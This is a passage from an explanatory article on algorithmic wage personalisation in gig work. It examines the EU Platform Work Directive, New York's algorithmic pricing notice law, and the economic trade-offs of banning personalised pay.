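Article 10 comes closest to requiring the measurements that would expose unequal treatment. Platforms must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, including whether workers are treated equally, and must involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent a repeat, such as changing the system or switching it off. However, the evaluation is only required every two years, and a system that retrains nightly goes through about 730 versions in that time. The platform also carries out the evaluation itself, so it could compare average pay for men and women, find no gap, and never compare drivers who often refuse trips with drivers who seldom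 do.

Article 11 gives a driver an explanation of any decision, a contact person to discuss it with, and a written answer within two weeks if she asks for a review. This would help the driver whose record wrongly showed 12 cancellations. It would do less for a driver who suspects that the platform makes her low offers because it has learned that she accepts them. The platform has to correct a decision that infringes her rights, but a $10 offer usually doesn't infringe any.

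A loss can also build up gradually, without any single decision that seems worth challenging. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who slowly drop in a marketplace's search results until clients stop inviting them. A driver whose pay offers fall by a few cents a week could lose income in the same way. Wang recommends records that link each change in a worker's ranking to a date, a type of job and the work available at the time, so that a reviewer can separate the algorithm's effect from a fall in demand. Article 11 also excludes people who count as business users under another EU regulation. That regulation requires platforms to explain their main ranking parameters but lets them withhold details that would help people manipulate the ranking.

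**Article 17** requires platforms to report average income and average weekly hours for people who work through them regularly. If all the drivers worked the same hours, the two platforms that paid an average of $15 a trip would file the same report, even though one of them paid two of its ten drivers only $11.

Some of the directive's less prominent rules may be more useful against a system that adapts to each person, because they help people gather their own evidence. A worker can have her data sent directly to a third party, such as a union. Platforms must provide a private channel where workers can contact each other and their representatives, which would make it easier to repeat the seven-phone test on a larger scale. Courts can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. Workers' representatives can bring in an expert if they need help understanding a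 planned system, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Representatives of self-employed drivers don't have this right to an expert, so a driver's access to expertise may depend on whether the law treats her as an employee.

The directive also forbids platforms from processing data to infer a worker's health, ethnic origin, union membership or psychological state, among other things. The prohibited inferences don't include the lowest pay a worker would accept.

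### After the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and about ten countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft shortly before the deadline.

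A directive binds governments, so a driver in Germany generally can't enforce these duties against a private company until Germany passes its own law. She can still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly. British drivers won't get the directive's protections because Britain has left the EU. The Court of Justice can fine countries that implement directives late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers. Unions told EUobserver that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law when they implement the directive, although the directive prohibits using it as a reason to lower protection.

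### A notice in New York

New York State requires much less. Since November 2025, its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required many businesses that use a customer's personal data to set a price to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The law does not cover workers' pay.

The notice is a rule explanation that states only one fact. Two shoppers who pay $20 and $25 for the same item could see identical notices, and neither would learn which data the shop used, whether the data raised or lowered the price, or what the other paid. If most shops display the notice, a shopper can't use it to choose between them. Some price differences also don't require a notice. If Instacart's price tests really were random and used no personal data, they would not have required one.

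The notice does give an investigator a starting point. A shop that doesn't display it is in effect claiming that its prices don't depend on personal data, which a paired test could disprove. If the shop displays the notice, it has admitted to personalising, so a regulator can go straight to asking how much, which the notice doesn't state.

### Disclosure, floors and bans

People who think platforms reveal too little propose different remedies. The claimants in Amsterdam want compensation and want Uber to show how it calculates pay. Cofone and Strandburg would start with outcomes, using error profiles to decide when to require further disclosure. Both approaches would let a platform pay each driver differently as long as it reports what it is doing.

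A guaranteed minimum works without any explanation, because a driver or an auditor can compare each payment with a known figure. Its value depends on which hours count. In California, a 2020 ballot measure sponsored by Uber, Lyft and other platforms guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for time on a job. With the state's 2025 minimum of $16.50, that came to $19.80 an hour. A driver who spent half her time waiting would be guaranteed only $9.90 for each hour in her car, plus a separate payment for mileage. A platform could also still personalise pay above the minimum, for example by paying reluctant drivers well and everyone else the legal minimum.

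Dubal wants a ban on algorithmic wage discrimination that workers can't sign away. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, has also argued for legal limits on wages that employers tailor with personal data. *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, an Equitable Growth policy brief that Dubal co-wrote, extends her proposal beyond ride-hailing. The proposal would prohibit employers from using real-time data to automate wage calculations or the design of bonuses and penalties. The brief examined 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers and judged 20 of them highly likely to enable such pay, in industries including health care, customer service and retail. Sixteen of the 20 link their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. Because the brief rates what the products make possible and didn't measure wages, it is better evidence that the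 tools are spreading than that employers already use them to pay people differently.

Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) went further in May 2026 and called for a ban on dynamic pay. Partington (2026) reports in *Dynamic pay on platforms such as Uber should be banned, says TUC* that the TUC published testimony from almost a dozen workers, some of whom compared their work to gambling. Uber replied that drivers say they choose Uber for flexibility, good earnings and benefits.

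These bans would cover different things. Suppose a platform pays every driver an extra $5 for trips from a crowded stadium. A ban on using personal data to set pay would allow this, because the bonus depends on the place, not the driver. The TUC's ban would probably end the bonus, and a strict ban on real-time data might too. Uber says it doesn't base offers on a driver's behaviour, so by its own account the narrowest ban would have little effect on it.

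### What a ban would cost

The main economic argument against a ban is that individual pay can create work that a single rate would not. In the earlier two-trip example, each trip is worth $16 to the platform, half the drivers will work for $10, and the other half need $14. A platform that must offer everyone the same rate chooses $10, so half the drivers turn the work down. A platform that knows the lowest rate each driver will accept offers $10 to some and $14 to others, and twice as many trips take place.

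The gain from a trip is its value minus the driver's reservation wage, however the two sides divide it. Averaged over all drivers, the gain per offer is

- **Single rate:** ½ × (16 − 10) = $3
- **Individual rates:** ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (16 − 14) = $4

A ban would therefore destroy $1 of value per offer. In this example the platform would bear the whole loss, because the $14 drivers are paid the least they would accept and so gain nothing by working. In practice, passengers might also wait longer.

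The argument fails if each trip is worth $19, because the single rate would be $14 and every trip would still take place. The ban would only move money from the platform to the $10 drivers. A real ban could eliminate work or only raise pay, depending on how many drivers a single rate would exclude. Nobody outside the platforms has the data to estimate that number well.

A ban could also hurt drivers who bargain, because a platform that couldn't use their records would have no reason to pay them extra to reveal their reservation wages. But most students in the St. Gallen experiment didn't hold out consistently, so many drivers may never get that extra pay.

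Uber defends dynamic pricing by saying that it can pay more for unattractive trips. This is a stronger argument against the TUC's ban than against the narrower ban. If nobody will drive to a remote village at 3 a.m. for the standard $18, the passenger is stranded unless the platform can offer more, which it can do without knowing anything about the driver.

Unlike any disclosure rule, the narrower ban would let an overseer detect likely violations by comparing drivers' offers. While the law allows pay to depend on a driver's history, a platform can explain almost any difference in pay by pointing out that no two drivers have the same history. If the law allowed pay to depend only on the trip, two screenshots of different offers for the same trip at the same moment would be strong evidence of a violation. The ban would also have to cover random trials, or the platform could attribute the difference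 to chance.

A ban on personalised pay would also have to cover how platforms allocate trips. Otherwise a platform could obey the ban and still personalise earnings by giving the best-paid trips to drivers who refuse low offers.
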